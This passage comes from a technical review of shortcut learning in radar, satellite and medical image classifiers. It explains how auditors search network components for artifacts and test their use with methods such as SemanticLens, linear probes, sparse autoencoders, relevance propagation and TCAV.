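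Each version had its own network, however, so the 63.3% shows that the background contains enough information to identify many vehicles, but not how much a network trained on full chips uses it. The new scenes provide better evidence of use, because including the background in training lowered accuracy there by 8 points compared with training on vehicles alone.

Still, the background explains only a small part of the failure on new scenes. Accuracy dropped by 74 points with full chips and by 64 points with target-only chips. Roughly two thirds of the visible area in the target-only chips was still ground and shadow, because the square was 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle about 45. Some background-only chips may also have contained part of the vehicle's shadow. At a depression angle of 15°, a truck 3 m tall casts a shadow about 11 m long, about the width of the blank square. But a shadow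 should help in any scene, and background-only accuracy on new scenes was close to that of the mask position.

The effect of removing the background from MSTAR images varies between networks. In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) found that two older networks became less accurate as the chips included more background, while Shaya's network became slightly more accurate. A small difference between full-chip and target-only accuracy is therefore not enough for an auditor to conclude that a network ignores the background.

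### Radar pretraining and viewing angle

Shaya tested whether learning from many radar images first makes a network pay less attention to the ground, using SARATR-X, a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. SARATR-X matched ConvNeXt on full chips but was more accurate on background-only chips, with 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. Filling in hidden parts may teach a model to represent terrain texture well, but Shaya did not test this explanation. SARATR-X still had low accuracy when the scene changed, with 16.8% on full chips and 26.1% on target-only chips.

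The highest published accuracy on new scenes for this kind of radar image is only 33.6%, achieved by HDANet, a network that Liu and colleagues trained to outline the vehicle as well as classify it. Learning to outline the vehicle may help the network separate it from the ground.

The viewing angle can also become a shortcut. Shaya trained networks on chips of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of 10 other types at 15° only. At 60°, accuracy on those 10 types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had training chips at that angle. The networks assigned 89.5% of these chips to one of the 30 types they had been trained on at 60°, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing. Apparently they had learned that a steep view indicates one of those 30 types. Unlike the ground texture, this cue is easy to check, because the radar operator knows the angle of every image.

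### Damaged houses in intact streets

Relief agencies use satellite images to map damaged buildings after a disaster. The main collection for training models to do this, xBD, pairs images from before and after 19 disasters and assigns each building one of four levels, from no damage to destroyed. Neighbouring buildings often suffer similar damage because they face the same wind or shaking. A model could therefore score well by judging a building from the damage around it instead of from the building itself.

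Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, tested whether nine models judge a building's damage by its neighbours. They compared each of the 53,850 test buildings with its neighbours within 64 pixels, or about 30 m. Only 3.6% of the buildings had a damage level that clearly differed from their neighbours'. The models gave the correct level for 94% to 96% of the buildings whose neighbours mostly had the same level. But they missed 32% to 50% of the damaged buildings in mostly intact surroundings, and reported damage in 22% to 43% of the intact buildings in mostly damaged surroundings.

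An isolated damaged building might simply be harder to recognise. To rule this out, the researchers moved buildings without changing their pixels. They cut out 500 damaged buildings, each with a narrow rim of ground, and pasted them onto vacant sites among intact buildings, in both the before and after images. They also moved 500 intact buildings to sites among heavily damaged ones. They report results for seven of the models, leaving out floods:

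- The models still classified the moved damaged buildings as damaged in only 11% to 23% of cases.
- They classified the moved intact buildings as damaged in 73% to 87% of cases.
- When the researchers erased the building and left only the damaged surroundings, the models still reported damage at 56% to 89% of the empty sites.

Pasting can leave a visible edge, but an edge alone would probably not make damaged buildings look intact and intact ones look damaged. The team also trained a model on tight crops that showed almost nothing except the building. It classified 90% to 91% of the moved damaged buildings as damaged, and only 4% to 5% of the moved intact ones. The building's pixels therefore contained enough evidence for the right answer.

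Even the tight-crop model missed 38% to 46% of isolated destroyed buildings, at least six times its miss rate for those among other destroyed buildings, so the neighbourhood is not the only cause of the errors. Isolated damage is rare in the training data and may look different, for instance because less debris surrounds it.

Floods are an exception, because a building's surroundings are a valid cue to flood damage. The damage scale used in xBD counts water around a building as minor damage, so a model must use the surroundings to apply the scale correctly. An auditor has to read the labelling rules before deciding that context is a shortcut.

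As a remedy, Guo and colleagues combined each existing model with two small additional ones. One is a tight-crop model. The other sees the surroundings, but in half of its training examples the researchers replaced them with those of another building from the same disaster, so that they no longer predicted the label reliably. The three models' probabilities p_k for each damage level c are then combined as

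ĉ = argmax_c Σ_k log p_k(c | x).

A level that any one model considers very unlikely has little chance of winning. For floods, only the original model is used.

With this addition, models classified 27–44% of the moved intact buildings as damaged, down from 73–87%, and overall scores stayed the same or rose slightly. The gain was smaller on real buildings, with 8–18% fewer errors on those whose condition differed from their neighbours'. Combining a model with two ordinary ones raised the overall score just as much but barely helped on these buildings, so the gain came from the addition's design. A model retrained on artificial images of isolated damage found 88% of such pasted buildings but was no better on real buildings that differed from their neighbours.

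The researchers also tested the remedy on the town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, which was not in any model's training data. There, 43% of the damaged buildings had mostly intact surroundings, compared with 10% in xBD with floods excluded. One widely used model found 1.4% of the destroyed buildings without the remedy and 32.4% with it. The other two models found about 42% with it, so all three still missed more than half.

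### Why random test images hide these shortcuts

Places close together tend to be alike, a property called *spatial autocorrelation*. A pixel of forest is usually next to more forest, and two images of adjacent fields often share soil, weather and lighting. If developers split such data at random, many test samples will have close neighbours in the training data. A network that has memorised the local background will then do well on the test without learning anything that works elsewhere. This could explain part of the background-only result on ATRNet-STAR, whose standard split is random. Shaya notes that chips of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates.

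Young (2026), in *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?*, worked out how much information is lost in this way. If pixels remain correlated over a distance of r pixels, an image of n × n pixels contains about

n_eff ≈ n² / r²

independent samples, leaving aside logarithmic factors. An image from the European satellite Sentinel-2 with 10,000 pixels on each side has 100 million pixels. With r between 20 and 50, it contains only about 40,000 to 250,000 independent samples. Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, developers who count every pixel will report a margin that is too narrow by a factor of about r.

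The accuracy can also be too high. In Young's simulations, a random split understated a decision tree's error by up to 2.8 percentage points. The effect can be far larger when a network classifies each pixel from a patch around it, since neighbouring patches share pixels. *Data Leakage in Patch-Based Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2026) found that, on images with many narrow colour bands, three deep networks lost 39 to 41 percentage points of accuracy when the training and test samples came from separate areas. With a random split, the overlap between training and test patches rose from 23% for patches 5 pixels wide to 77% for those 19 pixels wide.

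The usual solution is to hold out whole blocks of land. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) warns that a test pixel at the edge of a block can still be next to a training pixel, so the blocks need a gap between them. Young recommends a gap proportional to r. In the simulations, the advantage of being near the training area disappeared at a distance of about r.

According to *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), testing on held-out blocks can underestimate performance for a map whose test points are a proper random sample of the mapped area. The study reports both the held-out-block and random-sample figures and treats them as bounds on the true performance. The held-out-block figure is more relevant if the model will be used in a new region. A large difference between the two figures suggests that the model depends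 on something local, but doesn't identify it.

Separating the training and test areas would not expose the neighbourhood shortcut in damage mapping, because damage is clustered in new places too, just as other hospitals use chest drains. To find the shortcut, an auditor needs to look separately at buildings whose damage differs from that of their neighbours.

### Stripes, seams and blue haze

There is much less evidence about artifacts from sensors and image processing. Satellite images can contain watermarks, stripes, missing data and visible borders between tiles. Published demonstrations that a classifier uses one of these artifacts to predict a label are hard to find, and the better-documented cases do not show this.

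One artifact occurs in EuroSAT, a collection of 27,000 small Sentinel-2 images in ten classes of land cover. *A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) describes a "blue veil" on about 3% of the images, caused by unusual atmospheric conditions and noticeable once the images are converted to visible colours. The survey says the veil can lead models to detect water where there is none, and the affected images tend to be harder to classify. Blue is a reasonable clue to water, but the veil makes it misleading. This would differ from the horse tag shortcut because nothing suggests that the veil itself predicts a class. An insertion test with the same tint would check this explanation directly.

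The model TESSERA summarises a year of satellite observations of each location as a list of numbers, which other developers use as input for their own classifiers. *TESSERA v2* (2026) reports that the numbers from the first version contained stripes along the satellites' paths and abrupt seams. Many of the seams followed the boundaries of satellite coverage, where the number of usable radar observations changed sharply, rather than changes in land cover. The second version removed these seams in the areas shown in the paper.

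The first version therefore encoded how the satellites had collected the data. A classifier could have used this information if, for example, most labelled examples of one crop came from one side of a seam, but the comparison does not show that any classifier did.

Some of these artifacts have names. *Landsat30-AU* (2025), which pairs Australian satellite images with descriptions, used a text prompt to filter out unclear images. The prompt mentions sensor bands, stripes and areas of missing data, and an auditor could search for the same words.

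### What an auditor would have to type

All ten MSTAR vehicles stood on grass, so the obvious search term for the background, "grass", would find a component that responds to grass in general and does not separate the vehicles. The useful cue is a slight difference in the ground's texture or in its brightness relative to the vehicle. For instance, a difference of 3 decibels in the signal-to-clutter ratio means that the ground is about 1.4 times as bright relative to the vehicle, which nobody would mention in a caption. "Sparse damp grass" might describe the physical cause, but a person looking at the speckled chip could not confirm that the description fits.

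Joint image-text models may also represent radar images poorly. In early tests by Shaya, features from CLIP and from SARCLIP, a similar model for radar images, gave much lower accuracy on MSTAR than networks trained for the task. This is only indirect evidence that a typed search would fail, because the tests involved recognising vehicle types rather than matching descriptions of the ground.

The neighbourhood cue has the opposite problem, because it is easy to find words for it but those words do not isolate it. A search for "rubble" or "collapsed buildings" should find components that any good damage model needs, since rubble inside a building's outline is evidence of damage. Rubble is a shortcut only when it lies outside that outline, whereas a ruler in a skin photograph is a shortcut wherever it lies. "Intact house surrounded by collapsed houses" describes the cue more exactly, but a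 component could match it just by responding to the collapsed houses.

For both cues, searching with pairs of images is more promising than searching with words. An auditor can show the model the same vehicle on two kinds of ground, or the same house on two streets, and look for the components whose activations change. The auditor still has to suspect the surroundings first, but does not have to describe them in words.

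## How to search a model's components for a named artifact

An auditor can type an artifact's name into a program that ranks the model's components by how well they match it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program. *X-SYS* (2026) presents an interactive version with a search bar, where the query "pasta" brings up a component for carbonara.

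A component outputs only a number, which you can't compare directly with an artifact's name. SemanticLens therefore represents each component by the images that activate it most, and uses a joint image-text model to compare those images with the name.

### From a typed word to a ranking

The program runs the audited model on every image in the audit set and records each component's activation, averaging over the grid if the component is a channel. For each component, it keeps the m images with the highest activation.

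It then crops these images to the part that the component responds to. It finds that part with concept relevance propagation, which extends the method behind the heatmaps of the horse photographs to also divide a single component's activation among the pixels. The crop includes every pixel whose share is at least 1% of the largest share. Cropping matters because many artifacts are small. If a component responds to a copyright tag, its top images might all show horses, and without cropping it would look like a horse detector. The extension was not yet available for vision transformers, so Dreyer and colleagues located the relevant part from the activations of the image patches.

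The image-text model F converts each crop x into a vector, and the program averages these vectors. If E_k is the set of m crops for component k, the average is

θ_k = (1/m) Σ_{x ∈ E_k} F(x).

Averaging weakens what differs between crops, such as the background, and keeps what they share. On ImageNet, about 30 crops were enough for the average to stabilize. The team used 20 for skin photographs because that test set had only 2,533 images, compared with 50,000 for ImageNet.

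The image-text model also converts the query into a vector t, and an empty prompt into a vector t₀. The empty prompt is the same phrase with the artifact's name left out, such as "an image of a close up of" with nothing after it. The score of component k is

score_k = cos(θ_k, t) − cos(θ_k, t₀),

where cos is the cosine similarity. The program ranks the components from the highest score to the lowest.

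An invented example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose that an auditor searches for "watermark" in a model with three components:

| Component | Similarity to "watermark" | Similarity to the empty prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.01 |

A ranks first after similarity to a prompt that names nothing is subtracted from similarity to the query. B is the most similar to the query, but its crops are almost as similar to the empty prompt, so the word "watermark" explains little of the match. C is slightly less similar to the query than to the empty prompt, so the auditor has no reason to connect it with watermarks.

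The same thing can be seen in the algebra. If t̂ and t̂₀ are the two text vectors scaled to length 1, then

score_k = θ_k · (t̂ − t̂₀) / ‖θ_k‖.

The search therefore compares each component with the difference that the artifact's name makes to the prompt.

### Neurons, directions and learned features

Dreyer and colleagues searched individual neurons and channels. Searching them requires no further training, and an auditor can switch off a component to see how the model's behavior changes. However, a network may spread an artifact over several components or encode it only in polysemantic ones. Dreyer and colleagues found that the components of ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, were generally easier to interpret than those of vision transformers.

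A *linear probe* looks for the artifact in a whole layer at once. The auditor collects images with the artifact and images without it, records the layer's activations a for each, and fits a classifier such as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b)),

where p is the estimated probability that the artifact is present. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for the first group and low for the second. If the probe also works on images that it was not trained on, the layer encodes something that separates the groups.

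A *concept activation vector* is the direction learned by the same kind of probe. Scaling the probe's weights to length 1 gives v = w/‖w‖, which points from the images without the artifact towards those with it. Dreyer and colleagues made such vectors for rulers and plasters with a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups. An auditor can compute v·a to measure how strongly an image shows the artifact, or use v in a sensitivity score, which estimates how the prediction changes along that direction.

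*ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that both methods work on any trained model without access to its training data, if the auditor has enough labelled images. Neither method needs an image-text model that recognises the artifact. But the study warns that a probe can make a concept such as age or income look important merely because the concept correlates with the outcome. A similar problem arises if the auditor collects the two groups carelessly. For example, if every X-ray with a chest drain also shows a pneumothorax, the probe may learn to detect the pneumothorax. Pasting the artifact into copies of the same images avoids this, because the two groups then differ only in the artifact (and in any traces left by the pasting).

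A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions without being told what to look for. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, z, and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

z = g(W a + c), â = Σ_i z_i d_i + c′.

Here W is a table of weights, c and c′ are constants, and g sets most of the features to zero, for example by keeping only the largest few. Each d_i is a direction in the original layer. Training minimises the error ‖a − â‖², so the network must learn to describe each image accurately with only a few directions. Researchers hope that each direction will then stand for one thing. An auditor can treat the features z_i as components and search them as they would neurons.

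Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs that two models produced from 909,873 CT and MRI slices. The models were BiomedParse, trained on medical images, and DINOv3, trained on general images. For BiomedParse, the ten most useful features retained 87.8% of the original output's AUC on tasks such as recognising organs.

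To test whether the features had clear meanings, the researchers chose the 100 from each model that were most consistent in the organs they responded to. A medical image-and-language model described each feature from its top images, and a second run of the same model tried to pick the right description from five. It succeeded for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, where guessing would average 20. However, these features were the most consistent of several thousand, and their descriptions concerned anatomy, scan type and patient characteristics. The result is encouraging for features in general but is weak evidence about features for rulers or text tags.

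A low reconstruction error is not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder is useful. Wesp and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the output of a BiomedParse network with random weights. The best of these reproduced 91.5% of the variation in that output, but their AUC on the recognition tasks was at most 0.651, compared with 0.907 for the output of the trained BiomedParse network.

The evidence on how many features to use is mixed. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026), a study of models that outline tumours, detected failures best with 1,536 features, with eight active at a time. It suggests that medical images need fewer features than everyday photographs, for which around 10,000 is typical. But the F1 score, which reflects both missed failures and false alarms, was only slightly lower with twice as many features and 16 active (62.6, compared with 63.5). Wesp and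 colleagues had their best overall results with 8,192 features, the largest number they tried. A larger number is probably safer for a rare artifact, since a small autoencoder may not have a separate feature for it.

### Other ways to label a component

Search finds the components that match a given word, and labelling does the reverse. SemanticLens can do both. To label a component, it scores every entry on a list of descriptions and keeps the best one, or none if all the scores are too low.

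Network Dissection, an early labelling method from 2017, uses images in which people have outlined each object or texture. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, explain that it compares the region A where a channel is active with the outlined region M, and computes

overlap = |A ∩ M| / |A ∪ M|,

the area that the regions share divided by the area that they cover together. This requires outlines for every concept and works mainly for channels. CLIP-Dissect avoids the outlines. It uses a joint image-text model to estimate how well each label fits each image, and looks for the label whose pattern across the images best matches the component's activations.

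Bykov and colleagues' INVERT method needs only a list of what each image contains. For each component, it chooses the label whose images the component's activation best separates from the rest, as measured by the AUC. It can also combine labels, such as "boat AND NOT lake", and tests whether the separation could be due to chance. Bykov and colleagues tried it on the class scores of three ImageNet networks, where the correct label is known. INVERT chose the correct label for 73% to 87% of the scores, while Network Dissection did so for 19% to 20%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection because it had only rectangular boxes around the objects to work with.

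Dreyer and colleagues compared three of these methods on the first 200 components of the last feature layer in five networks. For each label, they generated 40 pictures with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, and measured the component's average activation on them. They rescaled these averages so that the label with the weakest response scored 0 and the strongest scored 1. The table gives the average score of the chosen labels for two of the networks. Broden and Paco are annotated image collections, and Paco's labels include many parts of objects.

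| Network and label list | Random label | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2, ImageNet classes | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| ResNet50v2, Broden | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| ResNet50v2, Paco | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet classes | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, Broden | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16, Paco | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

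No method is best in every case. SemanticLens did relatively well on Paco, possibly because it crops the images, which helps with small things such as the handle of a mug. This is mildly encouraging for finding artifacts, since many of them are also small. But the test measures whether a component gets a good label, while an auditor starts with a named artifact and has to find the component that responds to it. A method that labels most components well could still fail to retrieve the one that responds to a ruler.

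Labels based only on the top images can also be wrong because things occur together. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, give the example of a component that responds to cartons but gets the label "cat", because cats often sit in cartons. Their extension of SemanticLens pairs each top image with a very similar image that activates the component less than average. If p and n are the vectors of the two images, each of length 1, it replaces p with

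p − γ (p·n) n,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that p = 0.8c + 0.6f, where c stands for "carton" and f for "cat", at right angles to each other, and that the paired image shows only a cat, so n = f. With γ = 1, the result is 0.8c and the cat is gone. With γ = 0.5, half of the cat remains. In practice the two concepts may overlap, so removing one completely can also remove part of the other. The researchers report more accurate and more specific labels on both everyday and skin images. For a component that responds to chest drains, the paired images would ideally be similar X-rays without a drain.

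A fixed list of labels may also lack the right one. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose labels instead. An image generator draws five pictures of each proposal, the audited network processes them, and the language model is told which proposals activated the component most before it makes the next one. In one case the label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the concepts that LINE found were missing from predefined lists. On a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the component's activation separated generated pictures of the chosen label from other images with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.88 for INVERT. This test favours LINE, which selects labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the component. LINE is still promising for describing a component that matches nothing on the auditor's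 list, if the generator can draw the artifact.

### Settings that affect the result

The wording of the query affects the results. Using a phrase instead of the bare label raised SemanticLens's average on the 0-to-1 scale above from 0.497 to 0.542. Dreyer and colleagues averaged the vectors of several phrasings, such as "watermark", "a watermark" and "an image of a close up of watermark". An auditor should also try synonyms. For plasters on skin, the team's list included "band-aid", "patch or band-aid" and "blue coloured band-aid or patch".

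The query can also be a set of images, which suits artifacts that are hard to describe. But an X-ray with an unusual marker is still mostly an X-ray, so its vector will match many components unrelated to the marker. To correct for this, SemanticLens lets the auditor subtract the similarity to a background vector, just as it subtracts the similarity to an empty prompt for a text query. The natural background vector is the average vector of the same X-rays without the marker. Scores from text and image queries are not directly comparable, because two images tend to be more similar to each other than an image is to a phrase.

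The image-text model has to recognise the artifact. Among three general models, the average labelling score for SemanticLens ranged from 0.491 to 0.542, and the highest score came from Mobile-CLIP, a small model designed for phones. Dreyer and colleagues used WhyLesionCLIP, which its developers had trained on skin lesions, for all their experiments on skin photographs, so these do not show how much worse a general model would have been. A specialised model should represent lesions better, but a general one may have been trained on more images of rulers and handwriting. Before searching, the auditor can check whether the image-text model gives images with the artifact a higher similarity to the query than images without it. If it does not, the auditor cannot conclude anything from a low score for every component.

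Most studies search the later layers. Zaigrajew and colleagues argue that these contain the higher-level concepts that matter for safety, while earlier layers respond more to colour and texture. Labels are also less reliable in early layers. With Broden's labels, SemanticLens scored 0.534 in the first block of ResNet50v2, compared with 0.505 for a random label. In the last block, the scores were 0.448 and 0.086. Components in the last layer before the output also feed directly into the class scores. Bykov and colleagues examined the three components with the largest weights for "carton" in a ResNet18 and found one that responds to boxes and one that responds to Chinese text. Still, an artifact such as a colour cast or a compression pattern may be easier to find in early layers, and searching every block takes little work.

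The audit set must contain the artifact. Bykov and colleagues used INVERT to label one component with ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the best label was "African chameleon". They then added 100 pictures with text pasted over them, half with Chinese characters and half with Latin ones, and the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. With SemanticLens, the number of images with the artifact also matters. If it averages 30 crops and only five images have a ruler, at least 25 crops will show something else, even for a perfect ruler detector. It is therefore sensible to include at least as many images with the artifact as there are crops, and to spread them over several classes so that the crops have little else in common.

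No threshold for the score has a firm basis. Zero is a natural minimum, since a component below it matches the empty prompt better than the query. Dreyer and colleagues used 0.025 for a general survey of a network's components and 0.01 for a study of one class. A search always ranks some component first, even if the model has never encountered the artifact. One remedy is to run control queries for things the images cannot contain. If the best component for "ruler" scores 0.06, and the best components for 20 control words score between 0.03 and 0.07, the result for "ruler" is unremarkable. Significance tests like INVERT's need similar care, because about 100 components in a layer of 2,048 would pass at the 5% level by chance.

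The auditor should then look at the crops of roughly the top ten components, whatever their scores. Dreyer and colleagues define a component's clarity as the average cosine similarity between all pairs of its crops, which can help with this check. Low clarity means the crops have little in common, so their average may not describe any of them well. In a study with more than 200 online participants, the correlation between clarity and people's judgements was above 0.74.

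### What the search found in an ImageNet network

Dreyer and colleagues tried the search on ResNet50v2, a network trained on ImageNet. The query "watermark" returned components that respond to watermarks and other text overlaid on images. Researchers had found such components before, though more or less by chance. The query "person" returned, among others, a component that responds to dark skin. The network also used that component to recognise steel drums.

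They then audited the class "ox". They wrote one list of valid descriptions, such as "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and one of spurious descriptions, such as "grassland", "cart" and "palm tree". They gave each component a score for its best match on each list. To leave out components that hardly matter for the class, they used concept relevance propagation to estimate each component's share in the "ox" score, and dropped those whose share never reached 2.8% on any test image. The remaining components included some that matched horns and fur, but also some that matched "palm tree", "cart" and "Indian person". Many of the training photographs presumably show farmers working with their oxen.

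To see whether these cues affect the output, the team generated pictures that showed the cues but no ox, and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. For palm trees, people or carts alone, the AUC was above 0.98, so the network almost always scored the real photographs higher. For pictures with all three cues, the AUC fell to 0.91, so the picture without an ox scored higher in about 9% of pairs. "Ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring classes for more than half of these pictures.

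The audit had found no palm-tree component among those relevant to "ox" in a second network, VGG-16, and adding palm trees to the pictures affected that network's "ox" score much less. The search had therefore correctly indicated which of the two networks would respond to palm trees. One weakness of the test is that image generators also learn from photographs in which carts and oxen appear together, so someone has to check that the generator has not drawn an ox, or part of one, next to the cart.

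Dreyer and colleagues had found the palm trees, the people and a watermark without searching for them, in an earlier analysis of the same class. They had labelled the components from a list of body parts, breeds, farm work and landscapes. For three relevant components, nothing on the list matched better than the empty prompt, and the researchers found out what these responded to only by looking at their images. The one that responded to watermarks was also highly relevant to the classes "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". The class "safe" was also among those whose scores rose in the earlier experiment with pasted Chinese characters. A typed search for "watermark" works in this network, so the component went unlabelled because the list lacked the word. An auditor should therefore inspect every relevant component that matches no description and add any artifact found this way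 to the list of suspects.

Searching a large model can mean looking at hundreds of components. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses an AI judge for this, which sees the five chest X-rays that most activate a feature, with the active region highlighted. The judge rates the feature from 0 (genuine evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a clearly spurious cue). Its instructions mention that every pneumothorax case in the training data has a chest drain, so finding drains would not show that the judge can recognise an artifact nobody suspected.

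Dreyer and colleagues extended the audit to 26 other ImageNet classes, with about 15 valid descriptions for each. In every class, some of the relevant components responded to something spurious or to the background, such as snow for "shovel" and children for "screwdriver". This suggests that such cues are common, but not that they often cause errors, because a component counted as relevant if it contributed strongly to the class score for at least one test image. A short list of valid descriptions can also leave out legitimate features. The researchers tested generated pictures only for "ox", so for the other classes there is no direct evidence that adding the cue would change a prediction.

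## How to check that the model uses what the search found

A component that matches "ruler" is evidence of a shortcut only if rulers change the model's predictions. The model may encode rulers without using them. If it doesn't encode them at all, the match comes from how the auditor chose the images.

### A probe for rulers in a model that ignores them

Imagine a melanoma model with a layer that holds only lesion information. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the layer show without error whether the lesion is a melanoma. In the audit set, rulers appear in 90% of the melanoma images and 10% of the others, perhaps because doctors measure suspicious lesions more often. An auditor trains a linear probe to predict "ruler" from this layer. The most accurate rule available to the probe is to answer "ruler" for every melanoma and "no ruler" for everything else. If q is the share of melanomas in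 the audit set,

accuracy = 0.9q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9.

The probe classifies 90% of the images correctly, even though the model ignores rulers. The concept activation vector for "ruler", which is the probe's direction, is actually a direction for melanoma. A typed search for "ruler" can also wrongly return a melanoma component, because most of the images that activate it show a ruler. Cropping those images to the part that the component responds to helps only if the ruler lies outside that part.

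The auditor can expose the error by testing the probe on melanomas alone, where its AUC for rulers is 0.5. Choosing images so that rulers are equally common in both classes is better because it prevents the error. If half the images in each class have a ruler, this probe's accuracy falls to 50%.

Even a perfect probe can respond to the wrong thing, as Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with simple algebra. Let T be 1 if an image has a ruler and 0 if not, let N be 1 if the lesion is a melanoma and 0 if not, and compare the scores

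s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N.

Under s₂, every image with a ruler scores at least 1 and every image without one scores at most 0.5. Like the other score, s₂ therefore has an AUC of 1, but it also changes when only the lesion changes.

Klein measured this effect in two language models, using probes trained to predict a restaurant review's opinion of the service. In the probes' training data, opinions of the food and the service usually agreed. For one model, among probes with statistically equivalent accuracy, changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. When the two opinions were unrelated in the training data, the range was 2% to 28%. The experiment used text, but the same algebra applies to images.

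A layer can also encode a concept that the model has no use for. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the training sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and they did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word representations. Probe accuracy was only 60% to 63% in models that started with random word representations. Vision models pretrained on ImageNet could encode rulers or printed text for a similar reason.

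### Relevance scores

The weakest check of use is a component's relevance, its share of the class score for one image. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, starts with the class score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. If neuron j has activation a_j and connects to neuron k with weight w_jk, it contributes z_jk = a_j w_jk. The basic rule is

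R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik) R_k,

so each neuron receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed, and the total stays the same from layer to layer.

In the earlier carton example, an envelope with a date stamp scored 0.8 for its shape and 1.5 for the stamp. The stamp component's relevance is therefore 1.5 out of a total of 2.3, or 65%. In the version of the model that gave the stamp a weight of zero, the component's relevance would be zero. Unlike a search score, relevance depends on how the model uses a component.

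A heatmap sums the contributions of all components. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes how to separate them. In one picture of a dog, fur was more relevant than the eyes, which the ordinary heatmap did not reveal. But relevance does not identify the concept a channel encodes. If a channel responds to both rulers and hair, its high relevance may be due to the hair.

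Relevance scores may also not always reflect the whole model. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested eight methods of this kind, including layer-wise relevance propagation. For all but one, the explanations did not depend on the parameters of the later layers. This is a serious fault in an audit, because those layers determine whether a component affects the prediction.

The result may not hold for every version of layer-wise relevance propagation. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes the method as a family of rules and recommends that researchers justify their choice for each layer. Anders and colleagues, for example, used one rule near the output, another in the middle of the network and a third near the input. An auditor can test the chosen rules by replacing the weights of the last layers with random numbers and computing the scores again.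 If the ranking of the components hardly changes, the scores are not evidence that the model uses those components.

### Sensitivity along a concept direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed measuring how the class score responds when the activations move slightly in the direction of a concept. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, h the class score as a function of those activations, and v the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity is the directional derivative

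S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where ∇h lists how steeply the class score rises with each activation. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images).

In the carton model that uses the stamp, the class score is 2a₁ + 1.5a₂, so ∇h = (2, 1.5) for every image. With the correct stamp direction, v = (0, 1), the sensitivity is 1.5 and the TCAV score is 1. In the model that ignores the stamp, ∇h = (2, 0), so the sensitivity and the TCAV score are both 0.

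Now suppose the auditor's stamped pictures showed slightly more box-like objects than the unstamped ones, so that the vector was v = (0.1, 0.995). The sensitivity of the model that ignores the stamp is now only 0.2, but it is positive for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, the same as for the model that relies on the stamp, whose sensitivity is about 1.7. Because the TCAV score uses only the sign of the sensitivities, an auditor should report their size as well.

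Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by training each one repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a different set of random comparison images each time. They keep a result only if the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one network, this removed a spurious link between "dotted" and zebras. But the test would probably not remove the tilted stamp vector, because the same stamped pictures would tilt it in every run.

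Correlated concepts can produce badly tilted vectors. *ICON decomposition* cites an example by Erogullari and colleagues from a collection of celebrity photographs, in which beards and neckties appeared together almost only on men. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" pointed in nearly the same direction.

TCAV did well in an experiment with a known answer. Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of these pictures with different shares of wrong captions. To find out what each network used, they tested it on pictures without captions. All four relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, while for cucumbers some relied more on the caption. The TCAV scores closely followed this pattern. When 50 people judged from heatmaps whether the caption or the picture mattered more, they were right only 52% of the time, about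 the same as guessing.

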